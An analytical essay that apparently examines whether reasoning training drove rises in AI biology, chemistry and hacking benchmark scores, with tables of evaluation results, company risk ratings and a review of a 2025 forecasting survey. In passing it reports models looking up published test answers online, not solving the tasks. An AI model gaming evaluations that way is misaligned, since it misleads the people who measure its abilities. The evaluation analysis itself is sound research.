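Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* quotes a news report in which Andrew White, a chemist at FutureHouse, said at the time that observers had been disappointed by how little chatbots improved at supporting scientific work in the year and a half after GPT-4, and that the o1 series had changed that. His remark fits the scores on ProtocolQA, which FutureHouse wrote, but not those on VCT, where Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well without reasoning training.

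o1 also did better than GPT-4o on longer written answers. OpenAI asked 46 biology experts to compare the models' answers to long questions about biological risk with answers by human experts. They judged o1's answer more accurate in 75% of comparisons and easier to carry out in 80%. GPT-4o was roughly level with the human experts on both measures. Both models were research versions without the final safety training.

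On a scored test of similar questions, the research version of GPT-4.5 scored between 0% and 59% on the five parts, while the versions of o3 and o4-mini that OpenAI had trained to answer everything scored above 20% on every part. OpenAI used o1-preview to grade the answers after checking its judgements against a biosecurity expert's. Such a grader may still score answers written in the style of its own model family slightly higher.

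Reasoning models had no clear advantage at the routine computer work of a laboratory assistant, such as finding a published sequence or placing an order. OpenAI ran each model ten times on each of three such tasks and judged GPT-4 Turbo, a non-reasoning model from 2023, the best overall. Results also depended heavily on the agent software, since o1-mini completed the ordering task in all ten runs with one company's browsing software and in none without it.

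A cleaner experiment would give Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same questions with long reasoning on and then off. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* calls the model a hybrid. The comparison would isolate the effect of longer answers but not of reasoning training, because both modes share the same training.

### British tests in biology

The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives dates for several milestones but doesn't name the models that reached them.

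| Task | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | First model to beat experts with PhDs | Early 2024 |
| Troubleshooting experiments, in text | First model to beat the experts | Mid-2024 |
| Writing protocols | First feasible protocols | Late 2024 |
| Troubleshooting experiments, from images | First model to beat the experts | Mid-2025 |

The first two dates come before o1-preview and agree with SecureBio's. They are independent evidence, because the institute wrote its own questions and found its own experts. The other two come after o1-preview. Testers scored each protocol out of ten, giving it less than five if it lacked an essential component, and then tried some of the protocols in a real laboratory. Writing a protocol requires getting many steps right in a row, so reasoning training could plausibly help. But the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning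 model, also arrived in late 2024, and without the models' names nobody outside the institute can tell whether the first model to succeed was a reasoning model.

A date of this kind shows when the best score passed a fixed level, but not whether progress had sped up, since a steadily rising score will pass any level eventually. The pace can be roughly estimated from the institute's biology questions, on which experts scored 38%. Models scored about 40% below that in 2022, or 23%, and about 60% above it in 2025, or 61%. In log-odds, the best score rose by 0.7 up to early 2024, when it matched the experts' score, and by 0.9 afterwards.

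The rate was 0.4 to 0.6 a year before models reached the experts' level and 0.5 to 0.7 a year after, depending on exactly when in 2022 and 2025 the first and last models came out. Progress may have sped up modestly, but far less than in general capability, where the pace doubled.

On troubleshooting, by contrast, the best model score rose from 44% in mid-2024, equal to the experts' score, to about 83% by late 2025, almost 90% above it. This is a gain of 1.8 in log-odds, most of it after reasoning models arrived. The institute thinks reasoning and better agent software are probably reinforcing each other in general, but it doesn't estimate how much each contributed on this test. Language models graded the answers, and the institute is still working on how to check those graders.

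The British figures therefore suggest that ordinary models were enough to reach expert level at troubleshooting, and that reasoning models may account for much of the improvement since then. A forecast that models would stay below experts in 2024 would have been wrong even without reasoning models, but reasoning models could well explain the error in a forecast that models would stay just above experts in 2025.

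### Chemistry

There is much less evidence on chemistry. The British institute has more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions, on which experts score 48%. It says models' performance in chemistry is quickly catching up with their performance in biology, but it gives no separate date for when models passed the chemistry experts.

Reasoning training had a large effect on exam scores. On GPQA, o1 improved on GPT-4o much more in chemistry than in biology. Guessing raises the weaker model's score more, and correcting for it widens the difference between the two subjects, with gains of 1.5 in log-odds in chemistry and 0.4 in biology.

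The first release, o1-preview, had already delivered most of the gain in chemistry. *openai GPT o1* (2024), a blog post that relays OpenAI's figures, gives chemistry scores of 43% for GPT-4o, 60.2% for o1-preview and 64.7% for the full o1. The GPT-4o figure is higher than OpenAI's single-attempt score, so it probably comes from taking the most common of many answers.

Chemistry may gain more because its exam questions often require a chain of deductions, such as following a molecule through several reactions. Direct practice may also help, since chemistry made up nearly half of the science questions in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data, and other companies may have made similar choices. Either way, reasoning training would be the cause, so chemistry exam scores support the common-cause hypothesis better than biology scores do.

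It is unclear whether the same is true of dangerous chemistry. For the o1 card, OpenAI ran the chemistry part of WMDP and a test on the structures of organic molecules, but left the results out. It did publish one exercise covering both biology and chemistry. Experts from Signature Science, a national security company, tried to get a research version of o1 to help design new chemical or biological threats, then rated 22 of their 34 conversations as Medium risk and 12 as Low. The model summarised published work well, but the experts found no significant help with new and workable designs beyond what other resources already offered.

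By April 2025 OpenAI was prioritizing biology because it judged that biological threats could be more severe. Its *o3 and o4-mini system card* explains that it used biology tests to decide the combined rating for biology and chemistry. Anthropic made a similar choice. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 lists ten kinds of biological evaluation and gives chemical risks less than a page. A change in either company's rating is therefore not evidence of progress in chemistry.

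### Images, refusals and saturated tests

Models may also have gained from reading images better. More than two-thirds of VCT's questions include an image, and in the British tests, troubleshooting from images reached expert level about a year later than troubleshooting from text. But image reading can't explain the first wins over virologists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 33.6% is equivalent to 108 correct answers, and only 101 VCT questions have no image, so it must have answered at least seven image questions correctly.

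Better image reading, rather than reasoning, might account for some of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 in the table of VCT scores. o1 also beat GPT-4o on free-text ProtocolQA, which doesn't have this problem.

Refusals can distort scores far more. If a model gets 60% right when it tries but refuses 35% of the questions, counting refusals as wrong lowers its score to 39%, a drop of 0.85 in log-odds. That drop is bigger than o1's gain over GPT-4o on OpenAI's virology questions. In the most extreme case, the release version of GPT-4.5 scored 0% on all five parts of OpenAI's long-form test because it refused everything.

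Removing refusals before a test can therefore raise scores a lot without any change in ability, but it probably doesn't explain o1's gains in troubleshooting. OpenAI found that the release version of o1 scored 8 points above GPT-4o on ProtocolQA, and the research version scored 6 points above. If refusals had lowered the release version's score, the research version should have scored higher than the release version.

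Nearly every recent model scores close to the ceiling on WMDP, so the test can't measure what reasoning training adds. GPT-4.5 scored 85% and o1 and o3-mini scored 86%, while human experts score about 60%. The only higher score OpenAI reported at the time was 90%, from deep research, a reasoning system that can search the web and may have looked up some of the answers.

Web access also makes o3's results harder to interpret. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, browsing added 7 points to o3's score but nothing to o4-mini's. Only one version of o3 or o4-mini beat the median scientist on the free-text ProtocolQA, and that version could browse and would answer any question. OpenAI warned that people discuss published tests online, so a model that can browse may find the answers instead of working them out.

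The question format can change whether models appear to match human experts. On the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, o3 scored 78% and human experts 79%, according to AI Frontiers. On the free-text version, almost every OpenAI model up to o3 scored below the median scientist's 42%.

Developers often don't report enough to settle such questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) checked reports against STREAM, a list of details readers need to interpret a test. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met no more than 5 of 19 for any test. Companies also used different versions of VCT. OpenAI originally gave GPT-4o's score on the tacit-knowledge test as 69%, but that figure combined ten answers to each question, so it isn't comparable with GPT-4.5's later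 72%.

### Results from 2026

In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. It scored 52.0% on VCT and outperformed every virologist who had taken the test. Of the models SecureBio had tested, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before.

VCT scores rose by 0.43 in log-odds in the six months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3, which scored 43.8%, but by only 0.33 over the following year. Progress on VCT therefore slowed while general capability kept rising quickly. The test itself may be part of the reason. SecureBio noticed in 2025 that models consistently disagreed with the official answers to some questions. If the models are right, better models won't score higher on those questions, and the highest useful score is well below 100%.

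SecureBio has since written other tests, on which the GPT-5.5 version scored 56.2% for molecular biology, 64.7% for work with selected human pathogens, and 53.2% for rare knowledge that only a few leading experts have. It again beat every expert, except one who had answered only two of the rare-knowledge questions. Newer models didn't always do better. The older GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 63.2% on the rare-knowledge test, although SecureBio excluded the roughly 16% of questions it refused to answer.

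Leaving out refusals avoids penalising a cautious model, but it may inflate the model's score because the remaining questions may be easier. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the pathogen test, so its high score on the rest is based on few answers. The GPT-5.5 version refused 0.1%.

Training for a specific field also has limits. In June 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life sciences model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* reports that the model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every biology and chemistry test except the one on virology troubleshooting. OpenAI hadn't trained it specifically on virology, and it also did worse on that test than GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses about ten times as much test-time compute. So training in neighbouring fields did not carry over to virology troubleshooting, but longer reasoning may still help.

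### When companies raised their ratings

OpenAI's risk ratings, unlike its scores, put a reasoning model and an ordinary model at the same level. OpenAI rated o1, the reasoning model, Medium for biological and chemical risks because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. Two months later it gave GPT-4.5, the ordinary model, the same rating and explained it in almost the same words.

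In April 2025 OpenAI said that o3 was below the High threshold but that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. It had said the same about deep research earlier that year, and it expected models to cross the threshold soon. It first applied the High rating in July, to ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs on its own computer.

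OpenAI said then that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was rating the system High as a precaution. The date therefore shows when OpenAI was no longer comfortable assuming that its models were below the High threshold, which could have happened without a jump in scores that month. OpenAI had also moved the threshold three months earlier by redefining High.

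Anthropic also acted as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which its *System card* (2025) calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In Anthropic's trial, people who planned with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had judged that a fivefold difference would mean significant extra risk, so the trial result alone would not have met that threshold.

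Both companies have continued to apply the stricter treatment to later models, including some that were not their most capable. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6, from its mid-sized line, under ASL-3, as it had Claude Sonnet 4.5.

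## Why cyber scores rose

The first reasoning models scored only slightly higher on hacking tests than the best non-reasoning models of late 2024. Scores rose steeply during 2025 and again in 2026, when all the leading models were already reasoning models. Over the same period developers trained models on code and tool use, and testers gave them better software and much larger budgets. Both changes could have raised hacking scores without any further improvement in reasoning.

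### How testers produce a score

In a capture-the-flag test, the model controls a computer through agent software. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) used a simple loop, which US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe in their joint report on o1:

1. The software sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it has done so far.
2. The model replies with a command, for example to run a program or edit a file.
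3. The software runs the command on an isolated practice machine and adds the output to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the model submits the correct hidden string or runs out of messages.

On Cybench, US AISI gave each model ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks, with up to 100 messages per attempt. It reported both pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@10, the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts. Pass@10 makes more sense in hacking than in biology, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

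Hints can also raise a score. UK AISI's standard prompt gives little more than the location of the hidden string. In their earlier report on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that the model still failed three tasks after a person gave it information about the solution or corrected its course. On one task, it had the right strategy and part of the code but could not write a working program. Its main weakness on these tasks was carrying out a plan, and hints do little to fix that.

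Faults in the agent software also affect scores. UK AISI raised Claude's results by fixing a Python tool and changing how the prompt identified the target machine. US AISI tested the same version of Claude on Cybench for both reports, and its pass@1 score rose from 26.5% in the first to 29.8% in the second. A difference of three or four points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is more capable.

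### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The joint report on o1 gives the best comparison of ordinary and reasoning models from late 2024. These are US AISI's results on Cybench:

| Model | Type | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 21.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Ordinary | 26.2% | 32.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Ordinary | 29.8% | 35.0% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 25.8% | 35.0% |
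| o1 | Reasoning | 34.5% | 45.0% |

With one attempt per cyber task, o1 gained 0.7 in log-odds over GPT-4o, about a fifth of its gain on AIME. The October version of Claude, which is not a reasoning model, gained two-thirds as much as o1. The reasoning model o1-preview scored slightly below both versions of Claude.

o1's ten-point lead over Claude on pass@10 amounts to four tasks. The standard error on each score is about eight points, which makes the lead look like noise. But much of that error comes from the choice of tasks, and both models attempted the same ones. o1 solved everything that Claude solved and four tasks that Claude did not. If the models were equally good, all four would go o1's way about one time in 16, so o1 was probably a little better.

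Three of those four tasks were the cryptography challenges that no other model solved. o1 solved one of them in all ten attempts, another three times and the third only once. Reasoning training should give a model an advantage in cryptography, given how much it helps with mathematics.

On UK AISI's own tasks, o1 did no better than Claude. It solved 79% of the tasks rated at technical non-expert level, while Claude solved 90%. On the harder apprentice-level tasks, the report's results section lists 36% for o1 and 46% for Claude, but its summary lists 46% for both. There were only 13 of these tasks, so the two figures for o1 differ by just one or two tasks.

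These comparisons may understate what reasoning training had added by then, because the version of o1 that the institutes tested had trouble using tools. Even so, o1 kept solving new tasks late in its 100 messages, after the other models had mostly stopped. In the earlier report, cutting Claude's budget from 100 messages to 50 lowered its success rate by less than one percentage point.

Claude's score may also be partly due to the same kind of training as o1's, if the suspicions about Anthropic's early use of reinforcement learning are right.

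None of the five models solved any of the 16 tasks that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. Reasoning training had not yet enabled models to finish long hacking tasks.

### Larger gains between reasoning models

OpenAI reported much larger gains after o1. On its professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, o1 scored 23%, o3 58% and deep research 70%. Deep research may have found some of the answers online. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), software engineer Sean Peters reports that he caught models looking up solutions several times before he restricted their network access.

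Scores rose even faster later in 2025. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) collected results from Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards. The table combines these results with the earlier scores.

| Test | Earlier reasoning model | Later reasoning model | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's professional tasks | o1: 23% | o3: 58% | 1.5 |
| Cybench, one attempt | o1: 34.5% | Claude Opus 4.5: about 82% | 2.2 |
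| CVE-Bench, one attempt | GPT-5: 40% | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 80% | 1.8 |
| OpenAI's later internal tasks | GPT-5: 27% | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 76% | 2.1 |

CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in real web applications. The Cybench row compares results from different testers, and Anthropic used only a subset of the tasks, so the true gain could be much smaller. OpenAI's two sets of results can't be combined, because GPT-5 was a stronger model than o3 and its score of 27% must come from harder tasks or a stricter test.

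Even so, every gain in the table is several times larger than o1's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Cybench, which was 0.2 with one attempt and 0.4 with ten. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out only three months after GPT-5, and since both are reasoning models, the arrival of reasoning models can't directly explain the gain between them.

OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for programming, which suggests that training on code and tool use helped raise cyber scores. But that training may not be a separate cause from the reinforcement learning behind o1. Developers may have applied the same method to long computer tasks, which DeepSeek mostly had not done with R1. If so, the gains of 2025 came from using that method on a new kind of practice task. Developers have published too little about their training to confirm this.

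Attackers were also getting more out of the models. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 targets in 2025, and the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. This makes it unlikely that the higher scores came only from models being tuned to the tests, though it doesn't show how much better the newer models were.

### Larger budgets and better models

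Researchers can separate the effects of better models and better elicitation by changing only the model, or only its budget or software. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), has done both with a simulated attack on a company network.

The simulation, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and a model must complete each stage to reach the next. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that AISI gave each model a standard agent and five attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. When the record of earlier work grew too long for the model to read, software condensed it.

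AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8, almost six times as many. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. On this test, 18 months of new models improved results much more than a tenfold increase in budget. But the newer models differed from GPT-4o in everything from pre-training to tool use, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

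A study by Lyptus Research, a non-profit that Peters later founded, suggests that token budgets matter more. It measured time horizons for hacking, with help from ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task to 10.5 hours with ten million. At the pace Lyptus estimated for recent models, an increase that large would take about ten months.

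Part of that increase probably comes from giving the model a second try. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unofficial summary of the study, Lyptus used the larger budget only on tasks the model had already failed. Luck on these second tries could raise the score but not lower it, because the earlier successes still counted.

Larger budgets seem to have become more useful as models improved. In 2024, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100 messages instead of 50 made almost no difference. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from more tokens, and would probably improve further with more than 100 million. As in mathematics, extra compute helps most when a model can correct its own mistakes. Much of the improvement therefore came from training and budget together, and some gains that look like better elicitation depend on reasoning training.

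Agent software has also made a practical difference. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which people had eight hours to attempt capture-the-flag tasks, using the best models of August 2025 as chatbots. Even participants with some security background found the harder tasks very difficult. People without expertise can now solve all of them using an agent such as Claude Code. Both the models and the software have changed since the study, so it can't show how much each contributed.

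None of these experiments compares the same model with and without reasoning training, but general tasks provide some indirect evidence. *Think Fast* (2026) measured time horizons for models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. These horizons still doubled about once a year (estimates range from 246 to 387 days across fields), less than half the recent pace in hacking. The general tasks are very different from hacking tasks, but the result suggests that hacking ability would have kept improving without long written reasoning, though more slowly.

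### Where the trend bends

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. A horizon grows almost threefold a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

For the later estimate, described in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI used a simple agent and limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results from different models would be comparable. Experts had completed over a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and AISI used their estimates of how long the rest would take. It then calculated the task length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

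The 4.7-month estimate is fairly stable, since leaving out any one model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But it covers only the period since reasoning models arrived, so there is no earlier trend to show whether progress sped up when they arrived. AISI's revision from eight months to 4.7 is also weak evidence about late 2024, because AISI made it more than a year later.

Peters's first study goes back much further. He fitted one exponential curve to seven leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, and found a doubling time of about five months. The curve fitted well without a bend. However, he had no models released between March 2022 and June 2024, partly because companies had withdrawn them, so a change of pace in those years would be hard to see.

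Lyptus later found a slower long-run trend, with horizons doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since the start of 2024. This suggests a speed-up, but the researchers chose the 2024 starting point rather than estimating it from the data. It falls more than eight months before o1-preview, so the fit for recent models mixes ordinary models with more than a year of reasoning models.

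The long-run figures also depend on method. Lyptus used all five of Peters's original benchmarks and two new ones, but its doubling time since 2019 is almost twice as long as his. The horizons differ even more. Peters estimated a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025, and Lyptus estimated about three hours for the best models of early 2026. If both were right, horizons would have doubled about every two months in between, much faster than either study's trend.

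A more likely explanation is that Peters's setup held the models back. He gave them one attempt at each task and stopped them after 15 or 25 tool calls. US AISI had found that a limit of 15 messages significantly reduced every model's success rate on Cybench. If reasoning models continue to make progress late in an attempt, as o1 does, Peters's low limit would have penalised them most and could have hidden a bend in his trend.

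*Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, puts the Cybench score at 10% in early 2024 and 82% in November 2025. It calls progress relatively flat through late 2024, with most models still below 25%. Percentages exaggerate the change after o1. In log-odds, the rise from 10% to 25% is 1.1 and the rise from 25% to 82% is 2.6. By this measure, models were already improving before o1, and progress was roughly twice as fast in 2025 as in 2024.

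A doubling of pace is similar to what the Epoch Capabilities Index shows for general capability. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since o1-preview, close to AISI's own figure of 4.7 months for hacking. These similarities make a general improvement in writing code and using computers a more likely explanation than special training in hacking. The evidence for a speed-up around 2024 is reasonable, but the data are too sparse to show whether it began with o1 or a few months earlier.

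### The jump in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends implied. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 was typical of the best models in September 2025, a doubling time of 4.7 months implies an 80% horizon of about 45 minutes by April 2026. AISI's suite has six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt.

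The size of the jump is very uncertain. Six tasks is a small sample, experts have timed few attempts at them, and the longest takes 12 hours. A model that solves nearly every task could have a time horizon slightly longer than 12 hours or much longer. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models marked a new trend or an isolated break from the old one.

Results on AISI's simulated networks suggest that the improvement is real. In the earlier study of seven models, the best attempt at The Last Ones reached step 22 of 32. A later version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. That version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. Nobody defends these networks, and the attacker starts with access to them, so success doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected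 company.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that recent gains extend beyond a single family of models. Progress also seems to have sped up before Mythos Preview. *Import AI 452*, an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 were already above both of Lyptus's trend lines.

OpenAI's cybersecurity risk ratings rose in the same period. OpenAI rated o1 Low in December 2024. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High, a step that Irregular's *Offense at Scale* describes as precautionary. In September 2026, it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the highest level. These ratings are only a rough guide to when abilities changed, but both increases came more than a year after o1.

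The arrival of reasoning models probably does not explain the 2026 jump. AISI measured its 4.7-month trend over a period that began with reasoning models, so the trend already includes any benefit from their arrival. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend set by earlier reasoning models. Something must have improved faster than before, possibly pre-training, reinforcement learning, practice on computer tasks or AI's help with the research.

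A good reply to this argument is that developers can scale up reasoning training, so its effects need not all have come at the start. Developers can run the training loop for longer, start from a stronger base model and add harder practice tasks. Gains in reliability compound over many steps, so a modest gain can suddenly make a long attack possible. The later version of Mythos Preview fits this account, since AISI found stronger results without a new model release, though Anthropic may have changed more than the amount of reinforcement learning.

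If the reply is right, hacking scores in 2026 would have been much lower without reasoning training. That still wouldn't mean a forecast failed because reasoning models arrived. Someone forecasting in late 2025 knew about these models and could see a year of their results. Their mistake would have been to underestimate how much further the same training could go, or to assume that gains in reliability would raise scores on long tasks only gradually.

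## Forecasts by people who already knew of reasoning models

Anyone who made a forecast after September 2024 could take reasoning models into account. If earlier forecasters went wrong because they hadn't foreseen these models, later forecasts should be more accurate, and any large errors in them would need another explanation.

The best test is a survey that AI Digest, a publisher of explainers about AI, ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The same people forecast both general and dangerous capabilities for the end of 2025. o1-preview had been out for 11 weeks when the survey opened, and OpenAI announced o3 almost three weeks into the survey, so some people answered before the announcement and others after.

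### Who answered

AI Digest advertised the survey on Twitter and through its mailing list, and 421 people responded. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

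These views are common among people who work on AI safety and rare elsewhere. Epoch AI thought the respondents probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else, so the respondents' results are a poor guide to how well a typical economist or biologist would have done.

An unusual sample can still help find the cause of the errors. These people followed AI closely, and AI Digest's background notes on some of the questions listed o1-preview's scores, so never having heard of reasoning models can't explain the guesses that were too low.

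### Good forecasts, except on hacking

The table shows the median forecast for each of the survey's five benchmarks. OSWorld tests simple tasks on an ordinary computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. The errors are in log-odds, with 1.67 again taken as 100% for RE-Bench.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Best score at end of 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
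| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.5 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.6 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.0 |

The errors on the four general tests average out to almost zero. Respondents expected very fast progress and were about right, so people who knew of reasoning models didn't consistently underestimate general capability. They clearly underestimated progress only on the hacking test.

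Two of the outcomes are less certain than they look. The RE-Bench score is Gemini 3 Pro's on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch thought Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the 2024 and 2025 scores come from partly different tests. Epoch also originally recorded the best OSWorld score as 66.3%, and using that figure would halve the error.

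Knowing about reasoning models pushed some forecasts too high. Several respondents argued that SWE-bench's programming tasks were especially well suited to reasoning models, and that companies would compete hard on such a well-known test. Epoch found these arguments sound and was slightly puzzled that the best score stopped near 81%. Faulty questions probably weren't the reason, since models had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

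Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

Some respondents also gave an 80% range for each answer. If they had judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of the ranges would have contained the outcome. The share that did was 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 76% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. So even on Cybench, most of those who gave a range had considered the actual score of 82% possible. They did much worse on the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with only 58% of the ranges containing the outcome.

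### Before and after o3

The announcement of o3 had its clearest effect on forecasts for FrontierMath. Before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was roughly 11%, about 30 percentage points too low. o3 scored about 24%, exceeding that forecast before 2025 began. Among people who answered after the announcement, the median forecast was roughly 51%, about 10 points too high.

In log-odds, the early group's error was about 1.7 and the later group's was −0.4. The best score rose from 2% to 24%, an increase of 2.7 in log-odds, or 2.4 if Epoch's own result for o3, 18.7%, replaces the 24%. Either figure is larger than the early group's error, so a single reasoning model is enough to explain why that group's forecasts were too low.

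The early group knew that reasoning models existed, but they had no sign that the method would soon work on very hard mathematics. In Epoch's preliminary tests, o1-preview had solved 1% of FrontierMath, the same as GPT-4o and less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On RE-Bench it had scored 0.60 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.61. AI Digest told respondents that o1-preview would probably do better on FrontierMath with more trials, but a careful reader of these scores could still have concluded that reasoning training added little outside the tests OpenAI had chosen to publicise.

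The later group seems to have overreacted to o3. Epoch's analyst made the same mistake in May 2025, predicting that the best FrontierMath score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. The analyst later attributed the error partly to giving too much weight to o3's sudden jump.

AI Digest published the before-and-after comparisons for the other questions only as charts. It said that forecasts for RE-Bench were generally higher after the announcement. The median forecast across all respondents was almost exactly right, so the early group probably guessed slightly too low and the later group slightly too high.

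AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 of the ranked forecasters answered before o3 was announced and 275 answered after. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project's staff, ranked 41st overall and 8th among those who answered early. So only eight of the top 41 had answered early, compared with about 14 expected if the announcement had made no difference. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance. The ranking also covers revenue and public opinion, so better forecasts of AI capability may explain only part of the gap.

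Ajeya Cotra came third despite answering a week before the announcement. Looking back in Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had expected too much progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3's sudden jump surprised her. If reasoning models had generally surprised people like her, she should have guessed too low on most benchmarks.

Respondents chose when to answer, so the o3 announcement was not a true experiment. Those who waited until January also saw other news, and AI Digest updated some of the reference scores while the survey was open. On SWE-bench Verified, early respondents saw a best score of 55%, which rose to 62% during December. AI Digest later decided not to count o3's reported 71.7% because, by its account, the figure came from the best of five attempts.

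### The error on Cybench

AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured o1 at 45%, in tests published while the survey was open. Respondents therefore started from an outdated figure. Log-odds can be used to measure how much difference this made.

| | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Best score that respondents saw | 35% | −0.62 |
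| Best score actually measured | 45% | −0.20 |
| Median forecast | 62% | 0.49 |
| Outcome | 82% | 1.52 |

The total error is 1.52 − 0.49 = 1.03. Respondents expected a rise of 0.49 + 0.62 = 1.11 during the year. If they had expected the same rise from the true starting point, the median forecast would have been −0.20 + 1.11 = 0.91, or a score of about 71% instead of 62%. The outdated baseline accounts for 0.42 of the 1.03, or about two-fifths of the error. The other 0.61 is trend error, because scores rose by 1.72 from the true starting point, about one and a half times as much as respondents expected.

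This estimate assumes that the median respondent started from 35% and would have added the same increase to any other starting score. Some respondents probably chose a final score directly, perhaps by judging how many tasks looked too hard for a model. If so, a better baseline would have changed their answers less, and the true share would be below two-fifths.

The number of attempts matters even more. The 35% and the 45% both match the institute's results with ten attempts at each task. The 82% is a single-attempt score from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic had set up. With one attempt per task, o1 had scored 34.5%, so by that standard the 35% that respondents saw was almost exactly right and the baseline error disappears. The whole miss is then trend error, with scores rising nearly twice as much as respondents expected.

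The baseline error could instead be larger than two-fifths. Nobody had published a Cybench score for o3, but it did far better than o1 on OpenAI's own hacking tasks, and AI Digest expected it to have a considerable lead on Cybench too. When people answered after 20 December, the best existing model could probably already score well above 45%, though they had no way to look up its score.

Reasoning models made the baseline out of date. Respondents knew that o1 existed but not how well it could hack. Showing them a published score in time would have fixed this part of the error without anyone having to predict a change in training.

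The revenue question had a similar problem. AI Digest gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on numbers from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Applying the same forecast growth to the correct starting figure gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for nearly half of the error on a logarithmic scale. Outdated baselines can therefore cause large errors on questions that have little to do with how developers train models.

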